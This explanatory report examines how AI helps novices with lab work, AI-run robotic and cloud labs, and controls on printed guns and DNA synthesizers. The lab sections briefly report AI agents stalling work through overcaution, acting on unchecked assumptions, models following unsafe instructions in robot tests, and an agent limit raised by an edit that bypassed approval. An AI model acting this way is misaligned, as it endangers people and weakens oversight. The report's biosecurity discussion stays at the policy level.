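AI helps beginners far more when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had tried. The models often scored higher still when they worked alone, so the beginners were not making full use of them.

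One likely reason is that a beginner can't tell good advice from bad. In the Active Site trial, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task, which an expert might have noticed. Participants with AI ordered their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right ones. Many also used the models in a limited way, and 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work. But heavier users were not clearly better at growing cells, so telling people to use AI more might not have helped.

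*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Ten employees with no laboratory experience were asked to make bacteria produce a protein, and staff helped anyone who got stuck. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Even if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would happen about a quarter of the time.

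While preparing that trial, the team tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features. It repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, although its answers were so detailed that reading them slowed people down.

Models have improved a great deal since these trials. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts on written questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment. On questions that included photographs, models first overtook experts in mid-2025, about when the Active Site trial was running. AISI also reported that beginners in its internal studies had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures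 for these studies, so they cannot settle the disagreement with the Active Site results.

New AI models come out faster than trials like this can be run. One of the Active Site researchers, writing for the AI testing organisation METR (2026), notes that companies released four new frontier models during the trial, and recommends repeating it about every six months. The trial cost $1.9 million, or roughly $12,000 per participant. By November 2026 other researchers were using GPT-6 Astra, at least a generation newer than anything the participants had, to control laboratory robots. The 2025 results are therefore probably a lower limit on how much AI can help a beginner now. It is hard to say how far today's models exceed that limit, because the 2025 models already gave good answers on a screen, but few participants turned those answers into finished work.

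### An instructor in a headset

A beginner who cannot describe a problem might do better with AI that can watch the work. Lin, Zhang and colleagues describe such a system in *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025). They built it for a cleanroom at Harvard, where researchers make tiny devices with much the same methods as chip factories. Experts first did each job while the system recorded what they saw and, in some cases, how their hands and eyes moved. When a beginner later did the same job wearing a headset, AI models compared the live video with the written procedure and the recordings. The headset then displayed the next step and warned of mistakes such as opening a vacuum chamber too early. The system averaged 96% accuracy on four kinds of serious mistake.

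With this help, beginners operated a plasma etcher about as well as a typical experienced user and spun a liquid film to the right thickness on the first attempt. Beginners who had only the manual often failed to finish either job.

Improving on a manual is easy, so a comparison with a patient colleague or a good video would be more informative. Still, this approach suits tacit knowledge of the kind Collins found in laser laboratories, because a camera records where an expert puts the capacitor even if the expert never thinks to mention it. Once an expert has demonstrated the job, any number of beginners can learn from the recording. Hacker Fab's workshops could benefit, since several of them use copies of the same tools.

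### Letting AI set up the laboratory

A self-driving laboratory usually runs only the kinds of experiment that its engineers prepared it for. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Building Labs*, gave the preparation to AI agents based on GPT-6 Astra. A researcher supplies a scientific goal, photographs of the room, the machines' model numbers and a way to send them commands. The agents then work roughly like this:

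1. They build a simulated copy of the laboratory. If they cannot find a 3D model of a machine, they make an approximate one from photographs and manuals. A camera on the robot arm then helps them correct each machine's position.
2. They work out what the experiment requires that the laboratory cannot yet do, and plan the missing robot movements in the simulation.
3. They practise delicate movements on the real robot, because the simulation is not accurate enough for a tight fit. Force sensors show when a plate has caught on the edge of its holder.
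4. They turn each successful movement into an ordinary script. Asking a language model to direct every movement was too slow for chemistry, so the script runs without one and brings the agents back only when something unexpected happens.

In the main demonstration, the system made quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow under ultraviolet light. The agents wrote a program of 236 commands for an Opentrons OT-2 pipetting robot and checked it in a simulator. After a person approved the plan, the OT-2 mixed the ingredients in a 96-well plate. A robot arm then moved the plate in 19 steps, first to a sealing machine and then to a reader that warmed it and measured its glow for eight hours.

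People had mixed the stock solutions and loaded them into the plate that the OT-2 drew from. They also had to deal with problems during development. Some machines failed without reporting an error, so the agents could not detect the failure. The agents sometimes acted on assumptions they should have checked, and at other times were so cautious that the work stalled. When two agents disagreed, they could keep arguing until a person settled it.

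The agents also worked on RoboChem-Flex, the chemistry system with about $5,000 of parts. In about 90 minutes they built a simulated copy of it and a model of its 28 liquid channels. After calibration, they could predict to within 1.4 seconds when liquid would reach a sensor, on trips of five to ten minutes. But an operator had to help them find the right depth for a needle, which the cameras couldn't show.

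These examples are impressive, but a success rate over 50 unfamiliar tasks, with a count of every intervention, would be much better evidence that the system can replace a specialist. Bai and colleagues say the next step is to measure whether it needs less engineering and less human help with each new task. They have only simulated their most ambitious scenario, in which a mobile robot carries samples between the floors of a building.

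### A cheaper recipe from an expensive laboratory

A cloud laboratory is an automated lab that takes customers' instructions remotely and sends back data. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to a Ginkgo Bioworks cloud lab in Boston. They wanted a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells.

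GPT-5 designed plates that each held 78 recipes, with four copies of every recipe. Software rejected any design the robots could not carry out. The robots then mixed the ingredients and measured how much protein each well produced, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next plates. Six rounds took six months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a total of more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates, while Smith and colleagues count 29,527 on 480.

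The cheapest recipe made a gram of protein for $422, 40% less than the $698 that another research group had reported, and it made 27% more protein per litre. The $698 figure did not come from a side-by-side test. The $422 figure comes from small tubes that staff handled by hand. In the robots' much smaller wells, the same recipe made less than a tenth as much protein per litre, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture.

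Besides loading the machines, Ginkgo's staff changed the experiments. Early on, supposedly identical wells gave very different results, so staff reformulated some of the stock solutions. They also bought the extra ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. Before the fourth round, they changed the DNA and improved how they prepared the cell contents. In that round GPT-5 also gained access to the internet, data analysis tools and the rival group's paper, and the results improved sharply. Because so much changed at once, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Forty-six of the paper's 52 authors worked at Ginkgo, which suggests how much expert help the model had. OpenAI accepts that the work still needed experienced operators and that the result covers only one protein.

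Both prices per gram cover only the ingredients, not the robots, staff or computing. Suppose six months of all three cost $1 million. At a saving of $276 a gram, the project would pay for itself after about 3,600 grams, which might make sense for a drug company but not for a college. However, a laboratory that few people can afford can still spread a capability by publishing its results. Smith and colleagues published the ingredients of their six best recipes, and anyone with suitable tubes and pipettes can try them.

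### Easier to use, but no cheaper to own

AI can take over some skilled work on equipment that already exists. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent run an instrument that separates the chemicals in a sample and identifies them by mass. Chemists prepared 28 samples and set limits on what the agent could do. At one point it worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from a researcher, submitting 13 samples and interpreting 16 results. In total, 26 samples gave usable data, and the agent correctly flagged the other two as failures.

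An operator might have spent a long day on that. But AI did not make the equipment cheaper. The laboratory still had to own the instrument, and one of this type typically costs more than $100,000. The quantum-dot experiment needed an OT-2, a robot arm on a rail, a plate sealer and a plate reader that usually costs tens of thousands of dollars.

The saving from AI therefore depends on how much the equipment costs. The table compares two invented laboratories that each need 1,000 hours of setup and programming at $50 an hour.

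| | Expensive laboratory | Cheap laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $200,000 | $2,000 |
| Setting up and programming | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total without AI | $250,000 | $52,000 |
| Total if AI does 80% of the setting up and programming | $210,000 | $12,000 |

AI cuts the total by 16% for the expensive laboratory and 77% for the cheap one.

The table probably overrates the cheap laboratory, because AI can only correct errors it can detect. Bai and colleagues found that their robot could insert a plate into a tight holder only after they gave it a force sensor. RAINBOT, the converted printer, once dispensed nothing into a well and carried on. A camera or a small balance might make AI more useful on such a machine than a better motor would.

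### Designing parts and fixing machines

The same agents also designed a part and printed it on a cheap 3D printer, a Bambu Lab A1. Bai and colleagues had a homemade device that shines light on vials while stirring them, and one experiment needed a holder to keep the vials in place. The agents designed a holder with three openings and prepared the file for printing. A robot arm then lifted the holder off the printer, adjusted its position using a camera and pressed it into the device. Because the part had to fit an existing device, this task is closer to making a replacement gear than to generating a figurine.

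A hobbyist would have a harder time. The agents had a detailed 3D model of the device, while the owner of a broken appliance has to measure it, and an error of half a millimetre can make the part useless. The holder also carried almost no load, so a bracket or gear would need someone to test whether its layers hold. But a failed print costs little, so the owner can try the AI's first design, report what went wrong and print again.

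AI should be more useful for writing the programs that run machines. Several of the cheap pipetting robots need a lot of programming, and the builders of one Open Micro-Manipulator had to rewrite some of its software. The 236-command program for the OT-2 suggests that a language model can do much of this work. However, the agents could find mistakes in a simulator first, and many homemade machines don't have one. A wrong command may only waste some plastic on a printer, but it can break the tool on a milling machine.

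AI's usefulness for repairing instruments is harder to judge. Tom Sanfilippo had no instructions for replacing his electron microscope's gun, and a model that had read manuals for similar machines might have suggested an order of steps. It might also have invented a part, like the red buttons at Los Alamos, and in a machine that runs on thousands of volts, such a mistake could kill someone. Trials of beginners growing cells or answering questions on a screen are poor evidence of how well AI would help with this kind of work.

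### Renting a laboratory or building one

Someone who wants to automate experiments could send them to a cloud laboratory or build a cheap robot. A cloud laboratory spreads the cost of its equipment over many customers, and its staff prepare the materials and deal with faults. A customer could describe an experiment in ordinary language and have AI turn it into instructions, much as students can order a chip without learning to handle photoresist.

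Cheap robots cannot do all the same work. A complete reaction in the Ginkgo study had a volume of 20 microlitres, but RAINBOT cannot dispense less than 100. The study also included about 118,000 reactions, counting replicates. At five minutes per reaction, a small robot would need more than 13 months of continuous work.

Few people need that many experiments, and AI can reduce the number further by choosing them well. Liu and colleagues replayed the data from their 28 samples and let the agent decide which to measure. The agent found the best sample at about the seventh measurement, while a random order would take 14.5 on average. Halving the number of measurements helps the owner of a slow robot more than a company that can run hundreds of samples at once.

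Like a student chip workshop, a cheap robot is also better than a cloud lab for learning and for trying unusual ideas. Cloud customers have to ship any special materials and can use only the instruments on offer. They may get good data without learning to do the work themselves, and would then lose the capability if the company closed or raised its prices, as nearly happened to Tiny Tapeout when Efabless shut down.

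Cloud laboratories would therefore probably spread access to demanding experiments faster than cheap robots would, though the robots would probably spread more of the underlying skill. A small group may do best to work out a method on a homemade robot and pay a cloud laboratory for the few runs that need better equipment.

The two routes also differ in who can stop a dangerous experiment. A cloud laboratory's operator receives every order and can screen customers or refuse a request. The operator can't leave that to AI. Bai and colleagues cite tests on real robots in which GPT-6 Astra and other models followed unsafe instructions. Limits written into software are safer but also need protection. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the agent's measurement limit rose from 20 to 30 through a direct edit to the record that bypassed formal approval. That change was harmless and the researcher had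 asked for it. Someone with a homemade robot and a language model running on their own computer would not need anyone's permission.

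## Printed guns, drone parts and DNA synthesizers: what spread and which controls held

People have been able to download gun designs for 3D printers since 2013, so printed guns are the longest test of whether a cheap machine spreads a dangerous capability. The conditions are different for drone parts, which Ukraine's government wants people to make, and for DNA synthesizers, which still cost too much for most laboratories.

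### Thirteen years of printed guns

In 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, printed a working plastic pistol and put the design online. According to Police Chief Magazine's *3D Printing New Kinds of Crime*, people downloaded the files 100,000 times before the American government forced their removal. Few of those downloads seem to have led to a gun that police noticed. *3D Printed Gun Arrests in 2024 Steady, Yet Lower than 2023*, a count by the trade site 3DPrint.com, lists one arrest worldwide in 2013, 142 in 2023, and 342 in total by mid-2024.

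Arrests are very rare compared with the number of printers. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026) quotes an industry estimate of just over 3 million printers worldwide, which must be far too low because China exported 5 million in 2025 alone. Even with 3 million printers, 142 arrests would be one for every 21,000 machines.

Arrests don't show how many people make guns without being caught. A researcher who keeps a database of cases told SBS, an Australian broadcaster, that the true figure is probably much higher than his count because he relies on media reports. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, warns that more reporting may explain part of the rise since 2021.

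American police records show a clearer trend. WYSU's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025) reports figures that the campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety collected from 20 cities. Police in those cities recovered 32 printed guns at crime scenes in 2020 and 325 in 2024, doubling about every 14 months. Some of that growth may come from officers learning to recognise printed guns.

Printed guns are still a small share of the guns police recover. Everytown (2025) analysed 349,322 crime guns from a larger group of cities over the same five years, or about 70,000 a year. If half of them came from the 20 cities, about 1% of the guns police recovered there in 2024 were printed.

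Most homemade guns in American crime came from kits that people ordered by mail and finished at home, according to CBS News. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* shows that the number of suspected homemade guns of all kinds that police traced through ATF, the federal firearms agency, rose from 1,629 in 2017 to 27,232 in 2022, then barely changed in 2023, when it was 27,490. The agency didn't separate printed guns from the rest, and it didn't improve its tracing system to record them better until August 2024.

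The levelling-off followed a change in the law. In August 2022 a federal rule began to treat certain kits as guns, requiring serial numbers and background checks. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 2025. By then lawsuits and state bans had put the leading kit maker, Polymer80, out of business, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2025). Everytown found that recoveries of Polymer80 guns fell by 43% between 2022 and 2024. Everytown campaigned for these measures, so it has a reason to credit them, and recoveries of all crime guns were also falling. Still, the fall is much larger than any achieved against printed guns.

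### Why there are not more of them

The printer is no longer much of an obstacle. *Daring AM*, a summary of a study of 186 criminal cases worldwide, reports that people made most of the guns on entry-level machines. Some of the makers were teenagers. Police in San Jose, California, found 27 finished or nearly finished guns and two printers in an 18-year-old's bedroom, according to Everytown's *Leading the Way*. One capable person can evidently supply many others, so a count of makers understates the number of guns.

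But a printer cannot make everything a useful gun needs. According to RSIS's *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism*, guns made almost entirely of plastic can usually fire only once or a few times. More durable designs combine printed parts with metal ones, and every gun needs ammunition.

Many criminals also have easier ways to get a gun. David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center, which supports gun control, told NPR that printed guns were spreading fastest where gun laws were strictest and had mattered less where guns were easy to obtain. In New York City, which has some of the country's strictest gun laws, police recovered 33 printed guns in 2023 and 123 in 2024.

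The effect of Britain's strict laws is harder to judge because the country has no separate figures for offences with printed guns, as a minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Firearms* (2026). NPCC's *Stopping imports of firearms through collaboration* quotes a 2024 forecast by British police analysts that most future gun violence would involve converted blank-firers, which are noise-making pistols altered to fire bullets. The National Crime Agency's *National Strategic Assessment 2026 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2026) reports that shootings with these pistols have since fallen because the agency and its partners made them scarcer. Some criminals switched to better-quality counterfeit guns, though most could not get them. Total firearms offences fell by 9%, to 4,851, in the year to September 2025.

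The agency also says that owning a gun "remains aspirational" for many criminals who lack the money or contacts. A printer costs less than $300, so if a printer were all they needed, they would have guns by now. They may lack the skill or the ammunition, or they may not trust a plastic gun.

### Laws that would make printers check files

Two American states have passed laws that would require new 3D printers to check each design before printing it and block guns. The software would compare the design with a library of known gun parts and reject anything too similar, according to PBS's *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns*. Neither requirement applies yet, and either could lapse or stall if the technology does not work.

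New York acted first, in May 2026, by banning the sale of 3D printers that lack technology to block gun printing (New York State Senate, *Three-dimensional printers*, 2026). Under *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (New York State Senate, 2026), a working group has a year from its first meeting to recommend standards, and the state then has nine months to write the rules. If the group decides that blocking is not feasible, the state does not have to write any. Cowboy State Daily's *California, New York Aim To Ban 3D Printers* (2026) gives 2029 as the earliest date for the technology. The law's definition of a 3D printer includes computer-controlled machines that cut material away, so it would also cover the small milling machines that hobbyists buy.

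California's governor approved a weaker law, AB 2047, on 26 September 2026. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the sales ban depends on ASTM International, a private organisation that writes technical standards. From July 2027 the state's Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM has published a standard that shows blocking is feasible. If it has, the department gets up to two years to issue its own rules, and the ban begins a year after that. A standard published in mid-2027 could lead to a ban in mid-2030. If there is no standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking.

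An earlier version, from June, was much stricter. It had a fixed starting date, penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and a new crime of disabling the software to make guns, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). The legislature removed all three. Existing machines are exempt, according to Udinmwen's *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (2026).

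Other states have considered similar measures. Washington's proposal would also have banned the sale of printers without blocking software, according to Fabbaloo's *New York Proposal to Regulate 3D Printers Could Disrupt Manufacturing*. Another New York bill would make sellers run background checks on printer buyers. It was still in committee when Tom's Hardware described it in *New York proposes background checks for 3D printer purchases*.

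Everytown, which sponsored the California bill, argues that the technology already exists and that existing laws can be enforced only after someone has broken them. It points to teenagers who print guns they are too young to buy. This is the best case for blocking, because a teenager who downloads a popular file may give up when the printer won't print it. The bill's author also cited a seizure in Santa Rosa of three printers and 167 guns, but this is weaker evidence. 150 of the guns had obliterated serial numbers, and a printed gun doesn't normally have a serial number to remove, so most of these probably came from factories.

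The California Rifle & Pistol Association replies that skilled people will evade the software and criminals will buy printers in other states, while everyone else pays more. In *Why US States Are Pursuing 3D Printer Gun-Detection Laws*, Stevenson (2026) accepts that software could recognise particular shapes but thinks reliable blocking is basically impossible. The sales bans also wouldn't cover printers that people build themselves.

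False alarms may be a bigger problem than evasion, because gun parts are such a tiny share of what people print. Suppose that one print job in 100,000 is for a gun, and that the software catches 95% of those but wrongly blocks 0.1% of all other jobs. In 10 million jobs it would make these decisions:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Gun jobs (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Other jobs (9,999,900) | about 10,000 | about 9,990,000 |

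The software would block about 105 ordinary jobs for every gun. To reduce that to one ordinary job per gun, it would have to wrongly block only about one ordinary job in 100,000. This is difficult because a tube or a spring housing may look much the same whether it is for a gun or a garden sprayer.

Privacy depends on where designs are checked, and neither law specifies this. If the printer sends each design to a company's server, that company could see an inventor's unpublished product or a patient's prosthetic. Checking inside the printer avoids this, but the printer needs regular updates to recognise new gun designs.

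States can also act against the files. California already allows lawsuits against people who knowingly distribute gun files to most recipients. Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* asks whether such a file is closer to protected speech or to a gun part. A federal appeals court partly answered that question in 2026, in a case about New Jersey's law. It held that the Constitution can protect computer code, but that people who share code must show that it expresses something. The ruling makes laws against sharing files easier to defend in court, though courts can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

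### Drone parts in Ukraine

Ukraine shows how far cheap printers can spread a capability when the government helps. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, volunteers with desktop printers began making small parts for soldiers' drones, such as camera housings and antenna mounts. A volunteer network called DrukArmy now passes soldiers' requests to people who own printers, and drone companies run their own printers.

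Printing suits this work because the designs keep changing. Suppose that a mould costs $5,000 and each moulded part costs $0.20, while a printed part costs $1.50. The mould pays for itself after

$5,000 / ($1.50 − $0.20) ≈ 3,850 parts

If soldiers ask for a change after 500 parts, printing is much cheaper, and the new version can be ready the next day.

Printers are a very small part of the drones' cost. In March 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry said it planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones that year, which pilots fly using live video from the drone's camera. The budget was over 110 billion hryvnias, roughly $2.7 billion, or $600 per drone. If each drone needed one printed part that took two hours to make, the whole order would need 9 million hours of printing. That would take 1,500 printers, each running 6,000 hours a year. At $270 each, they would cost $405,000, or about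 0.015% of the budget.

The workshops still buy the motors, batteries, cameras, radios and circuit boards, or the materials to make them. Much of this comes from China, which has restricted exports of some drone components since 2023. Ukrainian companies have begun making more of these components, but often with imported chips and magnets. The restrictions raised costs and caused delays, but Ukraine still built millions of drones. The components are hard to withhold from one kind of buyer because ordinary consumer products use many of them too.

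Small workshops have gained a real capability, but the scale of production depends mostly on the state, which places the large orders and trains pilots. Its soldiers also tell the workshops what failed. Without the state as a customer, a workshop could still print the housings, but it would have far less money and no regular test results.

British criminals have no state backing and no war to learn from. The National Crime Agency reports that they use drones mostly to carry contraband into prisons, and that drone experts increasingly sell their services to several gangs. Gangs can afford the machines but still hire specialists, as the scholars who emphasise tacit knowledge would expect.

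### Why few laboratories make their own DNA

A benchtop DNA synthesizer is about the size of a small fridge and builds strands of DNA from a sequence that the user enters. Researchers use short strands all the time, for example in medical tests. The machine adds one chemical letter at a time, and a few strands go wrong at every step. If each addition works 99.5% of the time, the share of perfect strands after n additions is

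0.995^n

That gives about 55% at 120 letters but only 0.7% at 1,000, the length of a fairly short gene. Making long DNA therefore requires a more accurate process or some way to remove the faulty strands.

*Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found that the machines available in December 2024 could make DNA up to 120 base pairs long. A base pair is one letter of DNA and its partner on the opposite strand. The machine with that limit, DNA Script's SYNTAX STX-200, cost $292,000. Two other companies, Evonetix and Switchback Systems, said they would sell machines that could make whole genes, but gave no price.

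Most laboratories order DNA by post instead. If a supplier charges $20 for a short strand, the $292,000 machine has to make 14,600 strands, or about 152 full batches of 96, to pay for itself, even with free chemicals. Suppliers spread the cost of their equipment over thousands of customers, and IFP says some sell at or below cost. They can also adopt any chemical improvements that make the benchtop machines better. A laboratory's main reasons to own a machine are speed and secrecy. One supplier quoted $7,500 and 40 working days for a piece 12,000 base pairs long, and some researchers would pay a good deal to avoid that wait.

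Professional forecasters who worked with IFP expected the first benchtop machine that could make 5,000 base pairs in September 2028, with the middle half of their estimates running from August 2027 to May 2030. They expected the cheapest one to cost $190,000 in 2030 and buyers worldwide to have bought only 54, few enough for a manufacturer to know every customer. The middle half of those sales estimates ran from 11 to 172.

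DNA synthesizers were lightly regulated when IFP wrote about them. Export controls applied only to machines designed to make DNA longer than 1,500 base pairs, over twelve times the length the best machine on sale could make. The controls did not restrict sales within a country, and somebody had already violated them. Everything else was voluntary guidance. IFP proposed security certificates for the machines and standard checks on the sequences they make and the chemicals they use.

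As with printers, a synthesizer can check sequences itself or send them to a central service. IFP prefers a central service because it can update its list of dangerous sequences and detect repeated attempts, whereas an isolated machine can only refuse a sequence. Some customers won't connect a machine to the internet for fear of leaks. They can use a separate computer to get approval for a particular sequence, then carry the approval to the machine on a small security device. The screening service SecureDNA has already made this work. Encryption can also keep the sequence private during the check.

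### Screening the customer

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009, is an industry group of companies that sell DNA by post. Its members compare each ordered sequence with a database of dangerous ones, and check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the DNA. If something looks wrong, a specialist asks questions before the company makes it.

A DNA company can check orders more thoroughly than a printer can, because a printer has only a shape to check, while the company also has a name, an institution and a delivery address. But careful screening means paying experts and losing impatient customers, which is hard to sustain when some firms already sell below cost. Screening is voluntary, and in 2024 researchers at MIT reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled disguised test orders for DNA that they should have questioned.

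Governments have moved slowly towards making screening compulsory. In 2024 the White House published a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would require screening across the European Union. Compulsory screening would help the public, and it would also help suppliers that already screen, because their competitors would have to pay for the same checks.

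The staff of a cloud laboratory are even better placed to spot a dangerous plan, because they see the whole experiment and might recognise its purpose even if no single ingredient looked suspicious. But cloud laboratories do not appear to share a screening standard as the DNA companies do, so how carefully a customer is checked depends on the company. Because there are few cloud laboratories, they should find it easier to agree on a standard.

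### Comparing the control points

A control is easier to run when few sellers have to cooperate, and more effective when it also affects people who already own a machine.

| Control point | Who has to cooperate | Affects existing owners? | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun kits | A few manufacturers | Yes, if they need more kits | Recoveries of the leading brand fell 43% in two years |
| Converted blank-firers | Importers and sellers | Yes, if they need more guns | Shootings fell, but some criminals switched |
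| 3D printers | Every manufacturer and shop | No | Two state laws, with neither ban in force |
| Design files | Websites and everyone with a copy | Yes | 100,000 downloads before the first removal |
| Drone components | Many manufacturers, mostly in China | Yes | Ukraine still built millions of drones |
| Mail-order DNA | DNA companies | Yes, for DNA they cannot make | Many companies screen, but 36 of 38 failed a test |
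| DNA synthesizers | A few manufacturers | Only through updates or chemicals | Too few machines to tell |

The two controls with the best results restricted a nearly finished weapon. Kits and blank-firers had attracted people because they needed little skill, and many of those people could not easily find a replacement. Neither case had a control group, so other causes may have contributed to the falls. The British case also shows that some of the benefit disappears when criminals find a substitute. If gun kits stay scarce, printed guns may become the American substitute, and the rise in New York is a reason to watch for this.

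The drone and DNA cases lead to different conclusions about controlling materials. Motors have thousands of ordinary uses and many makers, so restricting them mostly delays a determined buyer. Long pieces of DNA come from specialised companies that already read every order. Screening those orders is a small burden on ordinary researchers, and a single failure could do enormous damage, so compulsory screening is worth having even though nobody has shown how many attacks it prevents.

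Such proof may never come, because attacks of this kind are rare. Even after ten years without one, the true rate could be as high as about one every three years, at 95% confidence and assuming attacks happen at random. It would also be hard to tell whether screening had worked or nobody had tried. Regular test orders, with published results, would be a much better way to check whether suppliers catch what they should.

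There is even less evidence on printers that block gun designs, because no state has yet required them. Before any ban begins, New York's working group could cheaply test the proposed software on a few million ordinary designs from the sharing sites and publish how many it blocks by mistake. An error rate of one in a thousand would mean blocking a few thousand harmless designs, such as garden sprayers.
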